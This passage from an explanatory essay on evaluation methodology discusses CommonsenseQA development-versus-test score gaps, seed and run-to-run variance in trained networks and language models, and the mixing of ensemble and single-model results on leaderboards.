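The development questions may be easier. CommonsenseQA divided its questions at random, so only chance could have made one set easier. The unpaired formula applies because the two sets contain different questions. RoBERTa's standard error is about 1.18 points on the development set and 1.33 on the test set, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.18² + 1.33²), or 1.77 points. A gap of up to 3.5 points would be unremarkable even without selection.

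The actual gap of 6.4 points is 3.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 1 in 3,000 random splits. If selection accounts for 1 to 3 points, the remaining 3.4 to 5.4 points are easier to attribute to chance. A gap of at least 3.4 points would occur in about 1 in 18 splits, and one of at least 5.4 points in about 1 in 400.

A gap in many systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 1,221 development questions and the same 1,140 test questions. If the development questions were easier than the test questions, every system would show a gap.

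Differences in question type do not explain the gap between development and test scores. Chen and colleagues sorted the questions by question word and found almost the same mix in both sets, with about 64% "what" questions and 28% "where" questions. This is only a rough check, because two "where" questions can differ greatly in difficulty.

On some benchmarks, the sets differ by design. For Cosmos QA, Huang and colleagues took the development and test questions from their best writers. This should not create a gap between those two sets, but it may make both differ from the training set. Questions held back from the training set would therefore be a poor substitute for the test set.

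### What the in-house split shows

CommonsenseQA was divided at random, so questions held back from its training set are a reasonable substitute for the test set. *KagNet*'s in-house split holds back 1,241 of these questions for testing, leaves 8,500 for training, and keeps the official development set. The answers to all of them are public, so a team can score as many runs as it likes and report the average instead of the best.

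Feng and colleagues did this with four runs per system. RoBERTa averaged 73.07% on the development set and 68.69% on the in-house test set, a gap of 4.4 points. The gap was 5.7 points for BERT-large and 3.8 for BERT-base, a smaller version of the same model. *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced by Graph-Text Alignment for Commonsense Question Answering*, which introduced the SEPTA system, lists both scores for RoBERTa and 13 systems built on it. Their gaps range from 2.9 to 5.5 points and average 4.0.

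A gap remains even when the test answers are public and scores are averaged over several seeds. Some selection also remains, because researchers still used the development set to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

Several of these systems also have an official test score:

| System | Dev, in-house training (%) | In-house test (%) | Official test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 73.1 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
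| MHGRN | 74.5 | 71.1 | 75.4 |
| QA-GNN | 76.5 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| GSC | 79.1 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| SEPTA | 79.6 | 74.8 | 76.6 |

The official scores are 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than the in-house ones. They come from separate submissions, for which teams could train on all 9,741 training questions and submit their best run. The extra training questions probably helped only a little. In SEPTA's experiments, training on all of the 8,500 questions instead of 80% of them raised in-house test scores by 0.2 points for RoBERTa and 0.7 for SEPTA. The comparison is rough, but the figures fit an easy development set better than an unusually hard hidden test.

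The gap also depends on the system and its training. The BERT-base version in *KagNet* scored slightly higher on the in-house test set (56.19%) than on the development set (55.57%), even though its developers had chosen the seed with the best development score out of at least three.

RoBERTa's 6.4-point gap is most likely due to both selection, which accounts for perhaps 1 to 3 points, and a development set that happens to be easier. The published scores aren't enough to separate the two effects more precisely.

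### Training on the development questions

A system may also have learned the development answers, either because its makers added those questions to the training data or because its language model was trained on web text that contained them. Only the development answers are public, so such a leak would raise the development score and widen the gap.

Leaked questions cannot be the main cause of the gaps described above, because the original BERT-large could not have learned the questions from the web and still has an average gap of 5.7 points on the in-house split. Google published BERT in October 2018, a month before Talmor and colleagues published CommonsenseQA.

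Leaks are harder to rule out for newer language models, which learn from far more text. If several models have been tested on both sets, an unusually large gap for one of them can be a warning sign that it has memorised the public questions. If those questions are just easier, every model should have a gap. *NitiBench+* suits this check because its public validation set has the same mix of legal domains as its private test set. However, each set has only about 500 questions, so only a large excess would stand out from chance. The check would also miss a model that had learned the answers to both sets.

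### A development set that chose the worst system

Selecting a system by its score on a small development set can inflate that score and can also pick the wrong system. In ChildSafeAds, a 2026 competition, systems had to label sponsored segments in children's YouTube videos by commercial type, product category and possible breaches of consumer law. The organizers provided 504 development segments and hid the labels of 503 test segments.

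Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026*, mostly chose their ensembles by cross-validation, splitting the training data into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four. For one of their four attempts at the commercial-type task, they chose the ensemble by its development score instead. That ensemble had the best development score of the four and the worst test score, 0.534, while the others scored between 0.594 and 0.646. In the consumer-law task, a change to the voting rule raised the development score from 0.715 to 0.732 but lowered the test score from 0.651 to 0.648.

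To test how reliable the development set was, the team split it into two halves with no channels in common and ranked 300 candidate ensembles on each. If the rankings reflected real quality, they should have been similar on both halves, but the correlation between them was only 0.06 for commercial type, 0.03 for product category and 0.37 for consumer law.

CommonsenseQA's development set is more reliable than that of ChildSafeAds. ChildSafeAds scoring gives every category equal weight, and one commercial type appears only twice among the 2,857 labelled segments, so a single segment can move the result noticeably. CommonsenseQA has more than twice as many development examples, and each counts equally.

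Cross-validation helped select better ensembles, but its scores also overstated their quality. One commercial-type ensemble averaged 0.823 in cross-validation and scored 0.621 on the test set. Part of the drop probably comes from selection, because Steigerwald and colleagues averaged only the best three of each model's five scores.

### How development scores end up beside test scores

Researchers often compare variants of their own system on the development set because they must wait two weeks between official test scores, and other papers then copy the development scores.

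The SEPTA paper could report only development scores for Social IQA and PIQA. It also used development accuracy to tune SEPTA's settings and decide when to stop training, but ran the rival methods with their original default settings. This gave SEPTA an advantage, and there were no separate test scores to correct for it. SEPTA leads on Social IQA by 0.35 points, or about seven of the 1,954 questions, and choosing settings and a stopping point by development accuracy could easily produce a lead that small.

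In *Solution of DeBERTaV3 on CommonsenseQA*, Peng, Li and Zhao (2022) used only development scores to claim the best CommonsenseQA result for a system without external knowledge. They trained DeBERTaV3, a language model from Microsoft. A single model scored 84.1%, and an ensemble of five scored 85.3%. Both figures are the best development results from training. According to a footnote, the team was sending its test predictions to the organisers while writing the report.

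The scores in their table are comparable because they all come from the development set. But the table leaves out T5 and UnifiedQA, which have no published development score and scored 78.1% and 79.1% on the hidden test. If DeBERTaV3's development score of 84.1% dropped by 4 to 8 points on the test, it would score between about 76% and 80%, so it might or might not beat them. Xu and colleagues (2021) had also already reported a higher development score, 84.6%, for DeBERTaV3 without external knowledge.

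The same system can also appear with different scores in different papers. Peng and colleagues list DEKCOR at 84.7%, its development score. *Learning Contextualized Knowledge Structures for Commonsense Reasoning* (Yan, Raman and colleagues, 2020) lists it at 80.7%, its score on the hidden test. A reader who compared DeBERTaV3's 84.1% with the lower figure would conclude that DeBERTaV3 beat DEKCOR, although DEKCOR scores higher on the development set.

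Websites that collect results from many papers can make this mistake on a larger scale. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Commonsenseqa* ranks systems by a single column headed "Accuracy" and does not name the split for any of them. Eleven of its first 20 rows match figures that papers report for a named split:

| Row on HyperAI's page | Accuracy (%) | Split | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
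| DeBERTaV3-large + KEAR | 91.2 | Development | Xu and colleagues (2021) |
| KEAR (ensemble) | 89.4 | Hidden test | Xu and colleagues (2021) |
| DEKCOR (ensemble) | 83.3 | Hidden test | Xu and colleagues (2020) |
| UnifiedQA | 79.1 | Hidden test | Feng and colleagues |
| T5 | 78.1 | Hidden test | Yan and colleagues |
| ALBERT (ensemble) | 76.5 | Hidden test | Feng and colleagues |
| QA-GNN | 76.1 | Hidden test | *QA-GNN* |
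| XLNet + GraphReason | 75.3 | Hidden test | Feng and colleagues |
| RoBERTa + HyKAS | 73.2 | Hidden test | Feng and colleagues |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 73.0 | Development | Xu and colleagues (2021) |
| RoBERTa | 72.1 | Hidden test | Feng and colleagues |

Both development scores put systems in the wrong order. GPT-3 ranks above RoBERTa on the page, but Xu and colleagues (2021) tested both on the development set and found RoBERTa ahead, 76.7% to 73.0%. A single model that uses KEAR, Microsoft's 2021 method, also ranks above the KEAR ensemble, but the ensemble scored higher on both the development set (93.4% to 91.2%) and the test set (89.4% to 86.1%).

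For the remaining nine rows, including GPT-4o in first place with 92.54%, readers would have to check the linked papers to see which questions the systems answered. CommonsenseQA's official leaderboard avoids this problem because the organisers score every entry on the hidden test set.

The gap between a system's development and test scores can be larger than the gap between competing systems. HyperAI lists GPT-3 by its development score. If it listed RoBERTa the same way, at 78.5%, RoBERTa would rise from 19th place to ninth.

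## How much does a score change when the same system is trained or run again?

RoBERTa's 72.1% on CommonsenseQA's test set is the score of one trained network, which its developers picked from 100. Training the model again with the same settings but a new random seed would produce a slightly different network and probably a different score. The spread of scores across such repeats is the training variance. Unlike the error that comes from a limited number of test questions, it would remain even on an unlimited test.

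### What differs between training runs

Training involves several random choices:

- The network's starting weights. When researchers fine-tune a model such as BERT, most of the network keeps the weights it has already learned, and only a small final layer starts from random numbers.
- The order of the training examples. The network changes a little after each batch, so what it learns from one batch depends on the batches before it.
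- Dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few connections.

Hardware and software can also change a score. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, got different results from different graphics processors and from different versions of the same software library. Results for one of their five systems varied even when they fixed every seed.

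A table with one score per method therefore compares one run of each method, and another run could score higher or lower. If scores have the 0.45-point spread of Feng and colleagues' RoBERTa runs, two runs of the same method will differ by more than 1.25 points about one time in 20. QA-GNN leads Albert + PG on the official leaderboard by 0.5 points, which is less than that difference.

### Two systems that changed places

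The problem is older than today's language models. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of four decades of work, cites a 2011 paper that recommended repeated runs.

In 2016 two research groups published systems for named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Ma and Hovy reported a score of 91.21, compared with 90.94 for Lample and colleagues, and concluded that their own system was significantly better. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the system found. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, ran both groups' code again many times, changing only the seed:

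| System | Published score | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The two systems rank in the opposite order by median score, and none of the 86 reruns of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score. The medians are only 0.17 points apart and each system's scores span about a point, so a single run of each could have put either system ahead.

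Picking the run with the best development score did not always give the best test score. For Lample and colleagues' system, that run scored 90.31 on the test set, while the run with the second-best development score scored 91.00.

Reimers and Gurevych also trained 1,830 other network configurations twice each, on five language tasks. For named-entity recognition, the two runs typically differed by 0.38 points, and one pair in 20 differed by more than 1.08. The largest difference was on a related task, where the same configuration scored 82.5 with one seed and 74.3 with another.

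### A method compared with itself

In a follow-up paper, *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) measured how often chance alone produces a "significant" result. For each of seven tasks, they trained 100,000 copies of one network with different seeds and randomly assigned half to "method A" and half to "method B". The two methods were identical, so a test at the 5% level should have found a significant difference in about 5% of comparisons.

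They made the comparison in three ways. They compared single runs, then the run with the best development score out of 50 from each side, and finally the average scores of 25 runs from each side. Results for five of the tasks:

| Task | Single runs: significant (%) | Best of 50: significant (%) | Averages of 25: significant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event detection (ACE 2005) | 34.5 | 29.1 | 4.7 |
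| Named entities, German (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2 | 25.7 | 4.8 |
| Named entities, English (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Phrase chunking (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| Event detection (TempEval 3) | 10.7 | 9.4 | 4.7 |

Only the averages gave the expected rate of 5%. Choosing the best of 50 runs lowered the rate a little, and choosing the best of 100 barely lowered it further, leaving it at 21.1% for English named entities.

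Selection works only as well as the development set separates good networks from bad ones. Suppose network X has a true level of 80% and network Y has 76%, but luck with the development questions lowers X's score by two points and raises Y's by two. Both score 78%, so the developer may submit either, and the test score could easily be 81% or 75%. A small or unrepresentative development set makes such mix-ups more common, which widens the spread of test scores.

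At worst, the development score is unrelated to quality, and using it to pick the best of 50 runs is the same as picking at random. This was nearly the case on TempEval 3, where the correlation between development and test scores was -0.02. Among single runs, 95% of pairs were within 1.48 points of each other on the test set, and selecting runs by development score reduced that only to 1.41. Reimers and Gurevych recommend a development set about as large as the test set.

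### Better model or better method?

The significance tests in that experiment worked correctly. Many of the paired networks did differ in quality, even though the same method had produced both. The mistake is to conclude that one method is better than another because it produced the better network.

Someone choosing between two trained models only needs to give both the same questions and apply a paired test. It doesn't matter whether good design or a lucky seed made one model better, because the user gets that exact network.

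To show that a new training method tends to produce better models, a researcher needs to run each method several times with different seeds and tune both a similar amount. Reimers and Gurevych suggest comparing the average scores, or testing whether one method's runs beat the other's more than half the time. With paired runs, the second test needs at least six runs per method to reach the 5% significance level. More runs make it possible to detect smaller differences. For English named entity recognition, when a method was compared with itself, 95% of the differences were within 0.83 points with one run each, 0.35 with five and 0.18 with twenty.

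Published claims often confuse the best trained model with the best approach. Reimers and Gurevych cite a 2015 paper that called the winner of an image-recognition contest the "year's best approach", although the contest had compared only trained models.

### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

Those experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, found that BERT-large's scores also vary widely between runs, although nearly all its weights start every run the same. They changed only two random seeds, one for the starting weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the parameters, and one for the order of the training examples. On each of three small GLUE tasks, they trained all 625 combinations of 25 seeds of each kind, and on a larger task, SST, they trained 225.

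| Task | Validation examples | Earlier BERT scores | Best of all runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 | 6.9 |
| MRPC | 409 | 90.7 and 88.0 | 91.4 | 6.1 |
| CoLA | 1,043 | 62.1 and 60.6 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| SST | 873 | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.3 |

The large standard deviations come partly from failed runs, in which BERT did little better than always giving the most common answer. The two seeds contributed about equally to the spread.

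On MRPC, the best of 625 BERT runs beat the published scores of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The comparison favors BERT, since Dodge and colleagues expect the newer models would also improve with hundreds of attempts. BERT's best score is also partly luck, because it is the highest of many runs scored on the same few hundred examples.

Some seeds may be better than others. Dodge and colleagues found a significant difference between the best and worst seeds on every task, but this is weak evidence, because the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would usually differ significantly too. One set of starting weights also ranked in the top three on all four tasks, which is stronger evidence because it would happen in only about one such experiment in 200 if seeds made no consistent difference across tasks.

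### Expected validation performance

The best score rises with the number of trials, so a comparison of best scores is fair only if both methods had the same number. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the best validation score a developer could expect from any given number of trials.

Suppose a developer has already trained a model several times with randomly chosen settings. The best of n new trials is at most v only if all n score at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n score below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore:

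E(best of n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores, and the estimate of P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or lower. Unlike the formula for selection on the development set, which assumes a bell curve, this one makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

For example, suppose four trials scored 70, 72, 74 and 80. With n = 1, the formula gives their average, 74. With n = 2, it weights the scores by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives an expected best of 76. A rival method that always scores 75 would therefore look better than this one if developers ran one trial of each, but worse if they ran two.

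*Show Your Work* found such reversals in practice. On a five-way sentiment task, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had a higher expected score than a neural network for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, but a lower one for larger budgets. None of 50 randomly chosen conference papers from 2018 reported everything that *Show Your Work* recommends, so readers usually can't check for these reversals.

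The formula slightly underestimates the expected best score. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) traced this to the formula allowing the same trial to be drawn twice. In the example, the formula gives 76, but the average best score over the six pairs of different trials is 76.7. In one of the paper's simulations, the underestimate put two methods in the wrong order for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. Their corrected formula averages over sets of different trials, which is how the 76.7 was calculated.

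### Which sources of variation matter most

Most researchers who repeat a training run change only the starting weights. Bouthillier and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They used five tasks, including image recognition, two GLUE tasks with BERT and an immunology problem, and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 training runs for each source.

The largest source of variation was the choice of examples for the training and test sets, and the size of the test set explained much of that variation. Starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and data order produced about as much as starting weights did. When the researchers repeated the whole search for good settings 20 times, the results varied about as much as with new starting weights. The combined variation was of the same order of magnitude as typical published improvements.

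They then simulated comparisons between methods. Judging by a single run of each method produced a false winner in about 10% of cases and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. They recommend estimating how often method A beats method B when both train with the same seeds and data splits. They accept A as better if the result is statistically significant and compatible with A winning at least 75% of the time. With this rule, false winners fell to about 5% and missed differences to about 30%. Detecting such an advantage reliably takes about 29 training runs per method.

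### Language models vary without retraining

These studies date from 2017 to 2021, when researchers usually trained a new network for each benchmark. Current leaderboards mostly rank general-purpose language models, which nobody retrains for the test but which can answer the same question differently each time. This adds a source of variation for models bought through an online service, where Bouthillier and colleagues had counted only the test data.

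A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) says that larger models can give varying answers even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token.

The effect is largest on small tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill on mathematics tests, with ten seeds on the two smaller tests and three on the largest. Averages and standard deviations across runs:

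| Test | Questions | 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 52.3 ± 6.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 91.5 ± 2.7 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 94.1 ± 0.3 |

The larger model is clearly ahead on all three tests, but a single run on AIME could not show which of two models a few points apart is better. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists AIME 2024 scores from 18.3% to 36.7% for the smaller model across 16 seeds. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this spread but does not remove it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), another small model scored between 20.4% and 27.1% on one mathematics contest across three seeds, even with eight answers per question. Its average over four contests varied much less, between 34.0% and 35.3%.

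Agents work through a task in many steps, so their runs have more chances to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified's software issues. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their output and ended up trying different solutions. Even a 2.2-point difference is larger than the 0.8-point gain of a typical record in 2025.

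Chess-style ratings can vary even more. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax-M2 earned average ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483 in three runs on the same eight programming contests. Kimi K2's ratings stayed between 1919 and 1948.

Many scores are much steadier. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, gives the average of three runs for each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions and an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. A total score can also stay steady while results on individual test cases change. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, although its results on half of the 32 test cases switched between pass and fail across runs.

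### Prompts, settings and evaluation code

Scores also depend on the evaluator's choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature could move a model's average score by up to 15 points. Models trained to follow instructions did worse when the question came without the formatting they had seen in training, and a low limit on answer length lowered scores by cutting off long solutions. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points.

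The software used to pose the questions and extract the answers can also affect a score. S1.1-7B averaged 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one evaluation package and 17.7% with another, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill averaged 26.6% with both. Those averages come from only three seeds, so luck could account for much of S1.1-7B's 4.5-point gap.

Repeated runs reduce the error from random sampling, but they cannot correct for a prompt that suits one model better than another or for software that misreads one model's answers. A fair comparison therefore needs the same evaluation software for every model and an output limit high enough for each to finish its answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, so that a setting that suits one does not put another at a disadvantage. This tuning adds a selection step, which should not use the test questions.

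With these precautions, many published gains disappeared. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had reportedly raised the scores of three OpenRS models by 10 to 15 points. In ten runs on AIME 2024, those models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR, another model built on the same base, averaged 37.0%, a lead of about three standard errors for run-to-run noise. It also beat the base on the 2025 contest, by 30.3% to 22.3%. These runs are good evidence that DeepScaleR is better than its base, but they don't show whether its training method would work as well a second time, because all ten runs used the same trained network.

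### How much repeated runs can help

Running a model again reduces only part of the error in its score. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separated the parts by running 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. If a benchmark has N problems and the model attempts each R times, the variance of its score is:

variance = (B + W/R)/N

B is the variance in the model's success rate from problem to problem, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same problem. More runs shrink only the W term, while more problems shrink both terms.

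In this experiment W was small, because on about 80% of the problems the models got the same result, pass or fail, in all five attempts. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. Twelve of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models remained unresolved. W would probably be larger at temperatures above the 0.3 used here.

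By the same formula, the small DeepSeek model's standard error on AIME 2024 is about 8.3 points with one run and still 6.9 with ten, because the test has only 30 questions. Repetition helps more in a paired comparison, where much of the error from the choice of questions cancels. If a reader cares only about those exact questions, B drops out of the formula and enough runs can remove nearly all the error. Combining the answers of several runs into one, unlike averaging their scores, changes the system being tested.

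### When retraining is too expensive

One objection is that nobody can afford to train a large language model 29 times for one comparison. Even Bouthillier and colleagues started every BERT run from the same pretrained model because repeating the pretraining would have taken too much time and computing power.

Researchers can still repeat the stages that take less computing. If a new method changes only the fine-tuning, they can fine-tune the same pretrained model several times, though the results may not carry over to other pretrained models. They can also search for good settings once and then vary everything else. In Bouthillier and colleagues' study, 100 runs of this kind took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when every run had its own search. Searching once is less accurate than searching for every run, but much better than changing only the starting weights. Dodge and colleagues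 save further computing time by stopping unpromising runs early. Expected validation performance needs no extra training because it uses trials the developers have already run.

When a method is too expensive to repeat even in part, its developers can still repeat the evaluation to support a claim that the specific model they trained is better. This is often cheap. Running three models twice more on all 60 tasks of *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for designing computer chips, cost $5.63. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark for particle-physics software, repeated its tasks five times with ten models and found an average standard deviation of 1.3 points, which is too large to rank models that differ by only one or two tasks.

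The best number of runs per problem depends on how much new problems cost. Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs per problem makes the best use of a budget if writing and checking a new problem costs as much as generating about 88 answers. If new problems cost less, more of the budget should go to them. Two or three runs are enough to estimate B and W, and so to judge whether more runs are worth paying for.

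## What changes when ensembles and single models share one table?

An ensemble, which combines the answers of several trained networks, usually scores higher than a single network and always takes more compute to run. Many leaderboards rank ensembles and single networks in the same column. Charts for newer language models can have the same problem when they compare one model's single attempt with another model's vote over 64 attempts.

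### How an ensemble gains

The simplest ensemble takes a majority vote. Suppose three networks each answer 80% of a set of two-choice questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The vote is right in both cases, so the ensemble scores 89.6%. Five such networks would score 94.2%, and nine 98.0%.

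The gain depends on the networks missing different questions, so that two right answers can outvote a wrong one. In practice, networks learn from the same training examples and often start from the same pretrained model, so they share many mistakes. Suppose all three networks miss the same 10% of the questions. To average 80% overall, each must get 88.9% of the remaining questions right, and the vote then scores 86.9%. Adding more networks that also miss those questions could not raise the score above 90%. If all three miss the same 15%, the vote scores 84.2%, and if they share every mistake, it scores 80%, the same as one network.

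The members' scores don't determine the ensemble's score, and voting can in principle even lower accuracy. If every question missed by one of the three networks were also missed by exactly one other, two wrong answers would outvote the right one on 30% of the questions, and the ensemble would score 70%. If no two networks ever missed the same question, it would score 100%.

An ensemble can also add up the scores its members give each option, which lets one confident network outweigh two less confident ones. If two networks give option A a probability of 55% over option B and the third gives it 10%, a majority vote picks A, but A's average probability is only 40%, so the ensemble picks B when it combines scores.

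*Autoencoding Language Model Based Ensemble Learning for Commonsense Validation and Explanation* (Ngo, Tu and Ngo, 2022) combines RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ELECTRA in an ensemble of this second kind. In one task, the model reads a nonsensical statement, such as "John put an elephant into the fridge", and chooses which of three reasons explains what is wrong with it. Alone, the networks scored 92.4%, 94.2% and 92.8% on 1,000 test questions. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have scored 98.7%, and all three networks would have failed together on fewer than one question.

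All three networks failed on 32 questions. At least two were right on 942, so a majority vote would have scored 94.2%, no better than DeBERTa alone. The ensemble scored 95.4% because it weighted the networks' scores, tuning the weights on the development set. It got those 942 questions right, plus 12 of the 26 that only one network got right.

A gain reported for an ensemble can come mostly from other changes. *Advancing Transformers' Capabilities in Commonsense Reasoning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports a 15-point gain over the previous best system on Com2Sense, a benchmark of paired statements, one true and one false. The new eight-model system judged both statements correctly in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for the earlier system. Without the extra models, it still scored 82.1%, so the ensemble added only 1.6 points. The researchers estimate that about 6.7 points, on average,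 came from a rule that assigned opposite answers at random whenever the system gave both statements the same answer.

### CommonsenseQA ranked two ways

Xu and colleagues (2021) list single-model and ensemble scores on CommonsenseQA's official test set in separate columns. The table below ranks the systems that came before theirs twice, once by single-model score and once by best available score.

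| System | Single model (%) | Ensemble (%) | Gain (points) | Rank by single score | Rank by best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEKCOR | 80.7 | 83.3 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| ALBERT + SFR | – | 81.8 | – | – | 2 |
| ALBERT + KD | 80.3 | 80.9 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| ALBERT + HGN | 77.3 | 80.0 | 2.7 | 6 | 4 |
| ALBERT + KCR | 79.5 | – | – | 3 | 5 |
| UnifiedQA | 79.1 | – | – | 4 | 6 |
| T5 | 78.1 | – | – | 5 | 7 |
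| ALBERT | – | 76.5 | – | – | 8 (tied) |
| RoBERTa + MHGRN | 75.4 | 76.5 | 1.1 | 7 | 8 (tied) |
| RoBERTa + KEDGN | – | 74.4 | – | – | 10 |
| RoBERTa | 72.1 | 72.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 11 |
| BERT + OMCS | 62.5 | – | – | 9 | 12 |

As a single model, ALBERT + HGN scores below T5, UnifiedQA and ALBERT + KCR, but its ensemble scores above all three, none of which has an ensemble entry. A reader who sees only the best scores might conclude that HGN is a better method than KCR, although KCR leads by 2.2 points when both are single models.

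The three systems that HGN's ensemble overtook might have kept their places if their developers had also entered ensembles. Six systems in Xu and colleagues' table, including their own, have both single-model and ensemble scores, and their ensembles scored between 0.4 and 3.3 points higher. ALBERT + KCR would have needed a gain of more than 0.5 points to pass HGN's ensemble, which five of the six achieved. UnifiedQA would have needed more than 0.9, which four achieved, and T5 more than 1.9, which three achieved. Six systems are too few for a firm estimate, but HGN's place in the combined ranking is clearly due in part to its rivals' missing ensembles.

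The rest of the order is stable. Nine of the systems have a single-model score, and 33 of the 36 pairs they form have the same order in both rankings. The HGN ensemble beats ALBERT + KCR by only about six questions and UnifiedQA by about ten, too few to be significant unless the systems gave nearly identical answers.

Ensembling helps some models more than others, so subtracting the average gain of 1.8 points from every ensemble score would not make those scores comparable with single-model scores. It would take 1.4 points too many from RoBERTa and 0.8 too few from DEKCOR. ALBERT + SFR has only an ensemble score, and the range of observed gains implies a single-model score anywhere between 78.5% and 81.4%, which could rank it anywhere from first to fifth among the single models.

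The gains vary partly because an "ensemble" can have any number of networks. DEKCOR's has seven, and Xu and colleagues' has 39. Training variance also affects the gain, because the single-model score usually comes from one training run.

### Ensembles on SQuAD

SQuAD 2.0 is a Stanford reading test made up of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passage does not answer. The first 14 rows of its official leaderboard are all ensembles. The top ensemble exactly matches the reference answer on 90.9% of the questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, in the 15th row.

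Many teams entered a system as both a single model and an ensemble, so the table also shows how much ensembling helps on one benchmark. It raised the exact-match score by about half a point for some systems and nearly three points for others.

Mixing the two kinds of entry can mislead a reader who wants to know which language model is the better starting point:

| Entry | Date | Exact match (%) | F1 |
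|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, ensemble | September 2019 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| ELECTRA, single model | March 2020 | 88.7 | 91.4 |
| ALBERT, single model | September 2019 | 88.1 | 90.9 |

ALBERT's best entry is a point ahead of ELECTRA's in exact matches, but with one network each, ELECTRA leads by 0.6 points.

Single models hold the first eight rows for SQuAD 1.1, the older version of the test without unanswerable questions. The BERT ensemble that Google entered in October 2018 is ninth, behind later single models such as XLNet and SpanBERT.

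### The case for counting ensembles

One reply is that an ensemble is a legitimate system. A user who asks a question has no reason to care whether one network or seven produced the answer. Large single networks also use extra computing to gain accuracy, and leaderboards still include them. If the table is meant to show what current technology can achieve, leaving out ensembles would understate it.

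SQuAD 2.0 offers some support for this view, because single models soon passed the scores of earlier ensembles. The ALBERT ensemble of September 2019 had an F1 score of 92.2. A single model first passed that score in June 2020, and one first passed the ensemble's exact-match score in January 2021.

The reply is much weaker when a researcher uses the table to show that one method is better than another. Almost any method can gain from an ensemble, so seven networks trained with a worse method may beat a single network trained with a better one. A fair test would use the same number of networks for both methods, chosen in the same way.

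Running time also matters to anyone who has to run the system. Steigerwald and colleagues entered the ChildSafeAds competition with nine voters for each of its three tasks. They report that their strongest complete nine-voter system takes 20.8 seconds to label one video segment on a single high-end graphics processor. One pass of Ministral-8B, the smaller language model they used, takes 0.52 seconds, and one pass of the larger, Phi-4, takes about two seconds.

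The team used three of the five available copies of each model, mainly because running nine voters takes fewer resources than running fifteen. Adding three voters for product categories raised the test score from 0.820 to 0.824, which the team regards as noise. They never submitted a voter on its own, so the test scores don't show how much of their success in two of the three tasks came from voting.

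### Many attempts by one model

A language model that picks its words at random can form something like an ensemble by itself. Its developers ask it the same question many times and combine the answers, which requires no extra training. Charts use several measures that are easy to confuse:

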